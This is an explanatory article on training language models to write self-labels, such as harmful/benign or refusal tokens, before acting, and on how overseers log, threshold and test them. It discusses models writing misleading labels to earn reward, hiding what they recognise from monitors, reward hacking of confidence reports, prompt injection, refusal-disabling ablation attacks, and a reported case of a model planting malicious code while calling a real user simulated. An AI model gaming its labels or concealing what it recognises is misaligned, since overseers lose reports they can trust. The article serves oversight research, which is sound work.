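# Training language models to label their inputs before they act

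## What a self-label is and what overseers want from it

A self-label is a language model's written classification of an input, made before the model answers or acts. It can be a special token or ordinary words. The model may label a request as harmful, or write what the user probably wants or which rule applies. Developers train models to write these labels so that overseers (the people and software that supervise a model) can see how the model classified a request as well as what it did.

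Suppose a user asks for instructions for building a bomb from household items. The model writes a marker that stands for "harmful request", then a refusal. Software removes the marker before the reply reaches the user and stores the marker in a log. When the next user asks how to open a spreadsheet, the model writes the marker for a harmless request, then lists the steps.

The simplest use of the marker is to log it. *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models* (William_S, 2023), a short proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggested searching the log for requests that the model answered despite a high probability of refusal, and for the users who send them. Because the overseer can read that probability directly, it can also be used to set a threshold. A model picks its words partly by chance, so one with a 99% probability of refusing will still answer occasionally. With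 a threshold, the software always refuses when the marker's probability passes a fixed level. The level can be lower for more dangerous requests. William_S imagined refusing at 50% for requests that are merely offensive, such as one for a racist joke, and at 1% for bomb instructions.

Overseers can also send doubtful cases to a person. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) documents a working version of this in OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for building agents (models that run commands and use other software). The model attaches a risk rating to each command it proposes, and if the rating reaches a configurable level, the agent pauses until the user approves or rejects the command. The rating describes the model's own action rather than its input, so it is similar to a self-label but not quite one. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents, OpenHands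 developers can now combine the rating with fixed rules and an external checker, and the most severe result applies.

Labels with categories also make auditing easier. Reviewers who compare a sample of logged labels with their own judgement may find, for example, that the model mislabels medical questions but rarely mislabels questions about weapons. They then know what to retrain.

### Why the label comes first

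A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again with the longer text as its input. A label at the start of a reply is therefore part of the input to everything after it. If x is the request, ℓ the label and y the answer, then

p(ℓ, y | x) = p(ℓ | x) × p(y | x, ℓ)

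The first factor is the probability that an overseer thresholds. If the marker is several tokens long, this is the product of their probabilities. The second factor is the probability of the answer given both the request and the label. A label placed after the answer could not affect it. But the formula doesn't determine how much a label placed before the answer matters, because the model can still read the request x and may work out its answer from that while ignoring ℓ.

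The first token of an ordinary reply can already indicate whether a model is about to refuse. *SDialog* (2025) recorded which token Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, was most likely to write first. For harmful requests it was "I", the usual opening of a refusal, with an average probability of 0.95. For harmless requests it was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26. A dedicated marker is a clearer signal, since "I" also begins many sentences that aren't refusals.

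A model learns to write self-labels during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages. In pre-training, a model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, and developers can teach self-labels at this stage by putting the right label before the answer in each example. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own outputs, then uses rewards and penalties to make good outputs more likely than bad ones. Developers can reward the answer, the label or both. They can also reward a "confession", a report that the model writes after its answer on whether it followed its instructions. Any such reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the developers measure success.

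### Where the idea came from

Labels in front of text were first used to steer language models. *CTRL* (2019) trained a model on text with a "control code" in front of each passage, so that a user could supply a code to determine the kind of text that followed. Later researchers tagged passages of training text as good or bad, started each reply after a "good" tag and barred the model from writing the "bad" tag. A forum post of late 2023, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, pointed out that the barred tag still had a probability just before the software set it to zero. An overseer could use the tag to monitor the model as well as steer it, by checking that probability at each token for signs of deceit or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training).

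In a January 2023 post, William_S connected self-labels to refusals by proposing to train a model to write a special token before every apology. The post noted that anyone with unfiltered access to the model can suppress the token, which may also suppress the refusals. To address this, William_S suggested training the model to refuse the important cases even without the token. The token's probability would then be a lower bound on the probability of refusal. *Refusal Tokens*, a 2024 paper, implemented a version of the idea but cautions that nothing guarantees the link between token and refusal.

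In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) asked a model whether a text was harmful, without training it for the task. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, then gave each response to a fresh copy of one of the models with an instruction to say whether it was harmful. The copy judged a finished response and took no action itself, but the experiment showed that a general-purpose model could recognise harmful text that the same model had just produced.

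### What a label can be about

The most common label marks whether an input is harmful, which takes only one word, but describing the user's intent takes more. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) uses a format with one sentence on what the user is trying to achieve, followed by "harmful" or "safe". A thief and an owner who has lost the key could ask the same question about how to hotwire a car, and the word "harmful" alone wouldn't show which of them the model had in mind.

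A label can also name the policy that applies. To label training data, *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) has a model go through every category of a written policy and return the ones that an answer would violate, or "Safe" if there are none. Rules that only sound relevant make this difficult. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply written policies, therefore includes "distractor" rules, which share the conversation's topic but which nothing in the conversation breaks.

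For agents, the source of an instruction often matters more than its content. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a web page or an email, and the agent carries them out as if they came from the user. In *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) have the model list the instructions it intends to follow before it replies. Ordinary software then traces each one to the part of the input it came from. If that part is untrusted, the system either alerts the user or masks the passage and runs the model again. This can work even if the model plans to follow the attacker's instructions, as long as it lists them.

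The last kind of label separates tests from real use. Developers need the results of pre-release tests to hold after release, and they may not if a model behaves differently whenever it thinks it is being tested. Models are poor at applying this label. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions said outright that they were in real use still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated. Mistaking a real person for a simulated one can be a worse error. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project during a cybersecurity test, while stating that the person was simulated.

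All these labels come before the answer, so they cannot guarantee that the answer is safe. Nor does a harmful request always lead to an unsafe exchange, since the model may refuse it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found that the request alone gave classifiers a useful signal about whether an exchange was safe, but that their precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) rose when they could also read the response.

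### The alternatives

Overseers have three other ways to get a similar signal.

An external classifier, or guard model, is a separate model that labels the input or output of the acting model. One set-up in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) instructs the model to answer with one word, "safe" or "unsafe", and software calculates the score from the relative probabilities the model assigns to those two words.

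An activation probe is a small classifier that developers train on the acting model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probes began as a research tool for finding out what information activations contain. Probes now serve as live monitors. The one in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) gives a new harm score at every token.

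A chain-of-thought monitor is a separate model that looks for signs of trouble in a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text written before the final answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used one to check whether GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was under evaluation. Golchin and Wetter (2026) object in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* that such monitors usually inspect a session only after it ends, when the harm may already have happened.

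### Measuring a label

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a label catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. In the experiment by Phute and colleagues, Llama 2, judging its own responses, had a recall of 0.96 and a false positive rate of 0.42 when the question about harm came before the text. It even flagged the steps for opening a spreadsheet. With the question after the text, recall was 0.98 and the false positive rate fell to 0.09. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms on its own responses in either order. The samples were small, and the researchers picked clearly harmful responses from Llama 2 by hand, so the high recall probably overstates how well the method works.

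Even a false-positive rate of 0.09 produces many false alarms when harm is rare. If that filter screened 100,000 texts of which 100 were harmful, it would catch 98 of them and flag about 9,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the texts it flagged would be harmful.

Moving the threshold trades missed harmful cases against false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds as the chance that a random harmful case gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Computing AUROC requires a graded score, such as the probability of a label token, so a log that records only the label word is not enough. Even when AUROC is high, the threshold an overseer has chosen can produce many false alarms.

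The other two measures concern what the model does. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, usually disguised, that the model answers. In work on prompt injection, it is the share of hidden commands that the agent carries out. Kang and colleagues cut that share from 100% to 8.5% in one web-browsing test against an attacker who adapted to the defence. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Neither measure means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

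### Accurate, used, sincere

A good score on recall and false positives shows only that the labels are accurate, meaning true of their inputs. Two other properties are easy to confuse with accuracy.

The first is causal use, which is how much the model's action changes when someone replaces the label and leaves the input the same. If an experimenter swaps "harmful" for "harmless" in front of the bomb request and the model refuses exactly as before, the original label, though accurate, had no part in the refusal. A label that looks like part of the decision but has little or no effect on it is performative. Sometimes the mismatch is visible without an experiment, as when the model writes "harmful" and then helps. The label-action gap is the share of cases in which a model states one judgement and acts against it.

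The second property is sincerity. A label is sincere if it matches what the model's activations represent about the input. Checking this requires some access to the activations, which probes provide. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) used small probes, each less than 0.2% of the size of the model they read, to detect harmful content, with F1 scores (a combination of recall and precision) of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks. These results come from a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. Still, if the model labels an input "harmless" and a good probe scores it as harmful, the label is worth checking. A missing label is harder to interpret. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from Reflection AI, counts how often the model mentions being in a test, and warns that a lack of such remarks is not evidence that the model is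 unaware of being tested.

A label is faithful if the model uses it in producing its answer and it matches what the model internally registers about the input. A faithful label can still be wrong. A cleverly disguised dangerous request may fool the model completely, so that its activations, label and answer are all those of a model handling a harmless request. The remedy is better training. A model that registers the danger and writes "harmless" anyway has a different fault, and training it on more examples of correct labels might only teach it to hide that fault better.

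What an overseer needs from a label depends on how they use it. If software blocks every request whose label passes a threshold, the label only needs to be accurate, because the software makes the decision and the model's reasons don't affect it. An overseer who reads the log to learn why the model refused also needs the model to have used the label in deciding. If the overseer worries that a model might conceal what it has recognised, past accuracy offers little reassurance, because the label could be wrong in exactly the cases where concealment benefits the model.

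## What theory says a label can and cannot guarantee

A model can write a label and still ignore it when it answers. The total probability of an answer y to a request x is a sum over every label ℓ that the model might write on the way:

p(y | x) = Σ_ℓ p(ℓ | x) × p(y | x, ℓ)

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes reasoning models with the same kind of formula, summing over all the reasoning texts a model could write. In both formulas, the factor for the answer is still conditioned on x. If a model ignores its label, p(y | x, ℓ) has the same value for every ℓ. The accuracy of the labels depends only on p(ℓ | x), which places no limit on p(y | x, ℓ).

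### Testing whether the label matters

Causal use can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

causal use = P(refuse | x, label set to harmful) − P(refuse | x, label set to benign)

A value of 1 means that the label settles the decision, and 0 means that it makes no difference. "Set to" means that an experimenter writes the label into the text, whatever the model would have written, and lets the model continue from there. Language models suit this kind of experiment unusually well. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes each new token as depending on the tokens before it and a random number drawn at that step. If the experimenter keeps the request and replaces the label, any systematic change in the answer must therefore come from the label. However, the new label may be one that the model would almost never write for that request, and what the model does next may then be a poor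 guide to its normal behaviour.

Suppose two models receive the same 100 harmful requests. Both label the same 90 "harmful" and refuse them, and both label the other 10 "benign" and answer them. Their logs are identical, and the label-action gap is zero in both. An experimenter then swaps the label on every request. In the first model 90 of the 100 decisions flip, and in the second only 5 do. If all the flips go in the expected direction, average causal use is 0.90 in the first model and 0.05 in the second.

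The second model may recognise harm internally, and that recognition may produce both the label and the refusal. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) distinguishes this common-cause structure from a causal chain, in which the written text leads to the answer. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) points out that different causal structures can produce the same observations and still respond differently to an intervention, so a longer log of different requests wouldn't separate the two models. Sampling the same request many times might, because only chance would then vary the label. If refusals change with the label from one sample to the next, the label is having an effect. But if a model writes the same label 999 times in 1,000, the overseer has very few samples with a different label to compare.

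*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) describes this in terms borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Changing the request while holding the written reasoning fixed gives the direct effect, and changing the reasoning while holding the request fixed gives the indirect effect. In the second model, nearly all the effect is direct. Real models show both patterns. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) found that some maths answers depended on the written reasoning and others did not.

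If developers retrain the first model to label better, its refusals should improve too, whereas retraining the second could improve its labels without changing its refusals. However, an attacker who alters a label controls most of the first model's decisions and hardly any of the second's.

Even a label that the model fully relies on when it acts may add nothing for some monitors. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading a model's reasoning as well as its prompt raises an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information that the reasoning carries about the monitored property beyond what the prompt carries. If a model always writes the same label for a given request, I is zero and so is the gain. A real monitor can still benefit from the label because, unlike an ideal one,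 it doesn't know exactly how the model will treat every request.

### Forcing the decision through the label

To guarantee causal use, developers have to close the direct route from request to answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, state the condition for chains of thought: once the reasoning is fixed, the answer must not depend on the input any further. For a label, that means

p(y | x, ℓ) = p(y | ℓ)

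A one-word label cannot meet this condition for a whole answer, because a model given only "benign" would lack the information needed to answer a question about spreadsheets. The label could meet the condition for just the choice between answering and refusing. But the model then has to read the request to write the answer, and it may still refuse at that point.

Longer texts can carry more information about the input. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write its reasoning and then answer with the question removed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 57.1%, against 63.3% for a version that could still see the question. The gap was larger on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, at 55.5% against 68.7%, but the restricted model did slightly better on two of the five tests. The average loss was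 about 3 to 4 points. A model could get around the restriction by hiding the question or the answer in its reasoning in a private code. However, Viteri and colleagues found that Llama's reasoning also helped other models, including the much older GPT-2, which makes an elaborate code unlikely.

Wang and colleagues left the question in place but blocked the answer tokens from attending to it. (Attention is how a model uses information from earlier tokens.) On one science test, this alone lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 86.2% to 84.4%. With extra training, the method averaged 74.88% over twelve pairings of model and test, about the same as the best rival method in each. Some information from the question still reaches the answer, because the model attends to the question when it computes its activations for the reasoning, and the answer tokens can attend to those activations. Information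 could pass through a label in the same way, since the thousands of numbers computed at the position of the word "benign" can hold far more about the request than the word itself.

Researchers ran into this problem earlier with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of human-readable concepts and then use them to predict the final result. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training requires each internal component to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information, in the worst case the entire input. Someone who edits the component to change its concept may therefore change more than they intended. Using yes-or-no concepts instead of graded values reduces this leakage but doesn't eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025).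 Some designs also give the final step access to the input through a channel that bypasses the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts this as a direct route for leakage. An ordinary language model that writes its own label always has such a channel, because it still has access to the input when it acts.

Developers can also train for causal use. *CASE* does this in part by pairing the original question with reasoning that leads to a wrong answer and rewarding the model for giving that answer. The equivalent for labels would be to put "benign" in front of a bomb request and train the model to comply. That would tie the action to the label, but a model that follows its labels this closely will answer every harmful request it mislabels as benign. The second model in the example might refuse some of those requests anyway, so its low causal use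 also has a benefit.

Agents offer a stricter way to hide the input. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) used one model to read untrusted text and another to act. The reader may pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. In their shopping agent, the acting model receives each product review as two whole numbers, which rate the review's support for the product and its relevance. These values cannot carry a hidden command. The restriction limits what can influence the action, but it does not make the label true. An attacker can still cause a wrong value, for example by getting a file wrongly marked as an invoice, as *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes.

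*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten purpose-built websites. The acting model saw placeholders instead of user comments and reviews, and asked a second model typed questions about them. In one set-up Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled both roles, which comes close to a self-label with an enforced bottleneck. The agents completed as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Other designs sacrifice more usefulness. Some make the acting model fix its whole plan before any model reads the untrusted text, and *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that these are less suited to long tasks such as software engineering, where the agent has to keep revising its plan.

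The simplest way to force the label to be used is to have software outside the model refuse whenever the label is "harmful". This guarantees only that "harmful" leads to a refusal, since the model may still refuse after "benign". It also turns every false alarm into a refusal that the model has no chance to correct.

### Paying for correct labels

The accuracy of the labels depends on training, not on a bottleneck or a rule. The obvious reward, one point for each correct label, fails when harmful requests are rare. If 1% of requests are harmful, a model that always writes "benign" is right 99% of the time. A useful classifier that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others is right only 97.9% of the time, so it gets a lower reward.

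Developers can balance the reward by giving 99 points for each harmful request the model flags and 1 for each harmless one it passes. Always writing "benign" then earns half of the available points, while the useful classifier earns 94%. But the model now earns more by writing "harmful" whenever the probability of harm is above 1%, so it will raise many false alarms.

The right-or-wrong reward also distorts the probability behind the label. If a request has a 30% chance of being harmful, a model that writes "harmful" 30% of the time earns 0.58 on average, while one that always writes "benign" earns 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the probability of writing "harmful" to zero, and an overseer who applies a threshold to that probability can no longer tell this request from one with a 1% chance of harm. *SanSi* (2026) says more generally that such a reward trains the answer and not the probability,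 and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that the resulting models will be overconfident.

A proper scoring rule fixes this by scoring stated probabilities so that stating the true one gives the best score on average. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the request was harmful, 0 if not), and lower is better. For the 30% request, stating 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.21, and stating zero gives 0.30. *SanSi* gets the same effect in reinforcement learning by subtracting the probability the model gave its choice from the usual 1 or 0. When developers know the right label for each training example, *Narrow Decision Models* favors applying the scoring rule directly, which has the same optimum and less random noise. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves that a version of the Brier score also works for confidence that a model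 states in words.

Under a proper scoring rule, a model minimises its expected penalty by reporting the probability it actually believes, but the benefit of doing so can be small when harm is rare. If 1% of requests are harmful, a model that always reports a zero probability of harm has an average Brier penalty of 0.01, so even a perfect classifier can reduce the penalty by only 0.01. The logarithmic score penalises confident misses far more heavily. Fine-tuning on labelled examples ordinarily uses this score, since the standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

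*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding the logarithmic score to a reward for correct answers can favour wrong answers. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. One with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. With the Brier penalty, an honest model's expected reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is right, so answers that are more likely to be right always have a higher expected reward. Damani and colleagues used the Brier penalty to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require several facts. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the plain right-or-wrong reward, and its accuracy was almost the same.

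### When the label decides the action

So far the label has earned a reward only for being correct. Suppose now that the action is bound to it: after "benign" the model answers and earns T, and after "harmful" it refuses and earns S. A correct label earns λ, and the request is harmful with probability p. "Benign" then earns T + λ(1 − p) on average and "harmful" earns S + λp, so the reward favours "benign" when

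T + λ(1 − 2p) > S

or, solving for p, when p is below ½ + (T − S)/(2λ). With T = 1, S = 0 and λ = 1, this holds for every p below 1. The model does best by writing "benign" even when it is 99% sure that the request is harmful. Raising λ to 3 lowers the threshold to 0.67, and even λ = 10 leaves it at 0.55.

The calculation assumes that the model maximises expected reward and has a good estimate of p, and that the developers grade labels correctly. It also assumes that a harmful answer still earns T, as it would if the developers rewarded helpfulness without checking for harm. The threshold depends heavily on this last assumption. If a harmful answer earned nothing, the threshold for λ = 1 would drop from 1 to 0.67, and if it earned −1, the threshold would be 0.5 for any λ.

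*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes the same underlying problem with a human forecaster. A mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, has a reason to exaggerate the risk. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster in a way that offsets the forecaster's stake in the decision. In the label example, the developers would reward refusing as much as answering (S = T), which puts the threshold back at 0.5. This works only if they know T, and in practice T varies from one request to the next.

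*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses the version in which the overseer chooses the approval rule. A model reports the probability that its action will succeed. It incurs a Brier penalty for misreporting and receives a reward of 0.09 on the same scale if the overseer approves. The overseer wants to approve actions whose true probability of success is at least 0.4. If the overseer approves any report of at least 0.4, a model whose estimate is between 0.1 and 0.4 gains by reporting 0.4, because the penalty for exaggerating by less than 0.3 is smaller than 0.09. The overseer can correct for this by requiring a report of at least 0.7. Reaching that threshold is then worthwhile only if the model's estimate is at least 0.4, so the overseer approves the actions it intended to approve.

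But the log now records every belief between 0.4 and 0.7 as 0.7. This misleads an overseer who reads the log to learn what the model believed, though it doesn't harm one who only approves or rejects. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any rule that sorts the cases perfectly makes some reports untruthful, and that reports become truthful again only if approval doesn't depend on them. The correction also requires the overseer to know how much approval is worth to the model. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows a related problem in practice. It considers rewards for correctness that vary with stated confidence, and demonstrates reward hacking of the confidence report on practical datasets.

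Developers can avoid the conflict by rewarding the label separately. The label tokens get credit only for being correct, the answer tokens get credit only for the answer, and the model can answer after either label. "Benign" is then the better label exactly when p is below 0.5. Some researchers argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn this kind of reward. But separate rewards loosen the link between the label and the action. As long as a harmful answer still earns T, and T is larger than S, the best policy is to label a harmful request "harmful" and then answer it. The label is accurate, and possibly sincere, but the label-action gap covers every harmful request the model recognises. To close the gap, developers have to penalise harmful answers directly or let software act on the label. If the model trains with the software in place, the conflict returns, because the label again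 determines whether the model can answer and earn T.

### What a label still offers

A fixed set of labels gives overseers and models a shared vocabulary. Anwar and colleagues trace a monitor's errors to misjudging what the model will output given its reasoning and misjudging whether that output is harmful. A label with a written definition should leave less to interpret than a page of free-form reasoning, although the model may still apply the definition differently than its overseers do.

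Reviewers can also measure the errors by auditing the logged labels, without access to the model's internals, but small distortions take many observations to detect. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of observed outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a shift of one percentage point takes about a hundred times as many outcomes as detecting a shift of ten.

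Finally, a label lets people intervene before the model acts. An experimenter can swap the label to measure how much it affects the action, and software can block requests labelled "harmful" even if the model ignores the label. Blocking adds protection only when the model labels a request "harmful" but would comply anyway. It would add nothing in the example of the two models, because the 90 requests labelled "harmful" are the same 90 that the models already refuse. It helps when a jailbreak stops the model from refusing but doesn't change the label.

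## Experiments with a single label token

Researchers have trained models to label their replies with a single token in two ways. *Refusal Tokens* (December 2024) puts the token at the start of every reply, where it steers the model towards refusing or answering. In *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Special Red Flag Tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) let the token appear anywhere in a harmful reply and trained the model to continue as if the token weren't there.

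### Refusal tokens

*Refusal Tokens* put a "refuse" token before each training response that was a refusal and a "respond" token before each of the others, then fine-tuned the model as usual. The model learns to write a refusal after "refuse" and an answer after "respond" because each token always comes before that kind of response in the training data.

When the model is in use, software reads the probability of the "refuse" token straight after the request x, and starts the reply with that token if

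P("refuse" token | x) > T

William_S proposed this kind of threshold, with a level T between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. But here the software only supplies the token and the model still has to write the refusal, so the threshold works only to the extent that the token affects what the model writes. The threshold lets developers change how often a model refuses without retraining it. The usual alternative is to train several versions on different proportions of refusals and keep the best.

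In the paper's example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, a novel by H. G. Wells. The reply starts with "refuse" and corrects the mistake when the threshold is low, but starts with "respond" and gives the date as 1952 when it is high.

The researchers used a dataset called CoCoNot, which has five categories of request that a model should decline or correct, so "refusal" here covers much more than harm. "Safety" covers harmful requests. "Incomplete" requests include questions with a false premise, "indeterminate" ones have no settled answer, "unsupported" ones need abilities the model lacks, and "humanizing" ones treat the model as a person, for example by asking for its personal opinion.

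The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general conversations mixed with about 10,000 CoCoNot refusals. In some versions they added about 1,000 borderline examples, harmless requests that closely resemble ones the model should refuse. The test had 1,000 requests the model should refuse and 379 borderline ones it should answer. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, classified each reply as a refusal or not, and its classifications matched the researchers' labels on about 91% of 150 replies they checked by hand. The results below are for ordinary sampling, with no threshold.

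| CoCoNot training data | Token | F1 | Borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | None | 0.900 | 31.8% |
| Refusals only | One refusal token | 0.914 | 32.9% |
| Refusals and borderline examples | None | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| Refusals and borderline examples | One refusal token | 0.940 | 13.3% |
| Refusals and borderline examples | Five category tokens | 0.935 | 11.6% |

Without borderline examples, the token made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. With them, the model refused more of the requests it should refuse and fewer of those it should answer, although there was only one borderline example for every ten refusals. The researchers suspect the size of the benefit depends on the model and the training settings, but they also saw a benefit with Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

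Nearly all of the improvement came from the four categories other than safety. The model trained on both kinds of example already refused 99.2% of the safety requests without any token, and the token raised this to 99.5%. The safety requests were too easy to show whether a refusal token helps a model turn down dangerous requests.

A second experiment shows the effect of the borderline examples more clearly. The researchers trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. When they trained it only on refusals, its refusal rate on trivia questions also rose, from almost zero to about 15%. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented this. The token alone limited these extra refusals only when the training data contained few refusals.

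### Separate thresholds for separate reasons

In the version with five category tokens, the model starts each reply with "respond" or with the token for one of the five reasons to refuse. The developer selects some categories and sets a threshold for them. If the most probable of the five refusal tokens belongs to a selected category and its probability is above the threshold, the software writes that token. Otherwise the software writes the most probable of the six tokens.

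The researchers set a threshold of 0.1 for humanizing and indeterminate requests, the two categories that their models refused least reliably. Refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% for humanizing requests and from 85.6% to 93.6% for indeterminate ones, while refusals of borderline requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. A threshold of 0.1 on the single refusal token raised refusals in every category, including to 22.8% for borderline requests. F1 was 0.946 with the category thresholds and 0.938 with the single one. However, the researchers picked the category thresholds by trying values on the same questions they used for the final score, so some of that small difference may be luck.

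Finding a threshold takes little compute because software can calculate the token's probability for each test request in a single step, without generating the reply. Comparing the resulting labels with the correct ones shows how accurate the labels are at each threshold, but not whether the replies agree with them.

Developers can also block a category token altogether. When the researchers did this one category at a time, refusals in the blocked category fell and refusals in the other categories changed little. This is a simple form of the label swap in the previous section, and it shows that the tokens have at least some causal effect on what the model does. Humanizing requests were the exception. Many of them resemble requests in other categories, so the model wrote a different refusal token instead. A model could decline to recommend a stock because it has no current prices, because it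 can't see the user's portfolio or because it shouldn't give financial advice. An auditor who finds "unsupported" in the log for such a request has learned one acceptable reason for refusing, but other reasons may also have contributed.

Blocking or thresholding a token also has no effect on refusals that the model learned from other data. In the experiment with dated questions, the rate of unwanted refusals did not fall below about 35% at any threshold. The paper attributes this to the general conversation data, from which the model had already learned to refuse some requests without writing the token.

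### How often the reply matches the token

The researchers counted how often the single-token model's replies agreed with its token on the CoCoNot test. After "refuse", the judge found 1,019 refusals and 29 answers. After "respond", it found 277 answers and 46 refusals. The label-action gap is therefore 75 out of 1,371 replies, or 5.5%. It is much larger after "respond" (about 14%) than after "refuse" (about 3%).

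Many of the 29 answers after "refuse" were replies to humanizing requests, and the paper defends them. When asked for its opinion on climate change, the version with category tokens wrote the humanizing token, said it had no personal opinions and then summarised the scientific consensus. The judge counted such replies as answers. Without the token, the model left out the disclaimer, so the token did affect the reply, in a way that a count of refusals does not show. The paper gives no similar explanation for the 46 refusals after "respond". These errors are less serious for an overseer worried about harm, because the model was more cautious than its label.

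The token also made the model more consistent. When the researchers sampled five replies to every request, all five were of the same type (all refusals or all answers) for 87% of requests with the token and 81% without it.

The token's probability is less reliable as a number. The refusal rate predicted by the probabilities differed from the model's actual refusal rate by an average of 0.27. Halving the model's raw scores before converting them to probabilities, a standard correction for overconfidence, reduced the gap only to 0.23. The logarithmic score used in fine-tuning favours accurate probabilities only for the mix of requests in the training data, and a deployed model will receive a different mix. Developers therefore have to find a good threshold by testing, as the researchers did, because a threshold of 0.3 does not necessarily mean "refuse when there is a 30% chance that refusing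 is right".

Even without a trained label, a model's first word contains much of the same information, as *SDialog* found with Llama 3 8B. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) collected about 3,000 chats and recorded the probabilities that several models assigned to each possible first token of the reply. They classified each chat using the three other chats with the most similar probabilities. F1 for refusals was 0.998 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.987 with GPT-4o, even though OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens. Refusals were easy to distinguish in this data, since they came from openly harmful prompts and most of the other chats came from everyday instructions.

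In Kainan and Zychlinski's work, the errors and side tests are more informative than the scores. Most of the harmless requests that landed close to the refusals were missing something. One, for example, asked for a translation of "the sentence below" but included no sentence. A request for a Black Forest cake recipe also moved towards the refusals once the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) ruled that recipe out. So the first token indicated what kind of reply was coming, whatever the reason, rather than specifically whether the request was harmful.

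A refusal token also classifies the reply directly and the request only indirectly, because the researchers chose between "refuse" and "respond" by looking at the response in each training example. Its accuracy could come entirely from predicting what the model was about to do anyway. The trained token adds a single number that needs no extra classifier, and a way to change the reply. The category tokens come closer to labeling the input, because they also give a reason.

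### Red flag tokens

Xhonneux and colleagues wanted their model to mark harm with a special token, the red flag. The model should write it whenever its reply is harmful or about to become harmful, even if a jailbreak has already got past its refusals. The provider's software filters the flag out, so users never see it, and they can't type it either.

The training data consists of harmful requests with harmful replies, and harmless requests with ordinary replies. The researchers obtained 32 harmful replies to each harmful request with an ablation attack, which disables refusal inside a model. For each harmful reply y to a request x, the training procedure picks a random position i, usually near the start, and inserts the flag there. Training then adjusts the model to minimize a number called the loss, which has three terms.

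The first term teaches the model to write the flag. At every position j from a starting point k up to i, it adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the flag:

flag loss = −Σ log p(flag | x, text before position j), summed over j from k to i

A position adds 6.9 to the loss if the flag has a probability of 0.001 there, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5. The researchers also tried counting only position i, but counting every position worked better.

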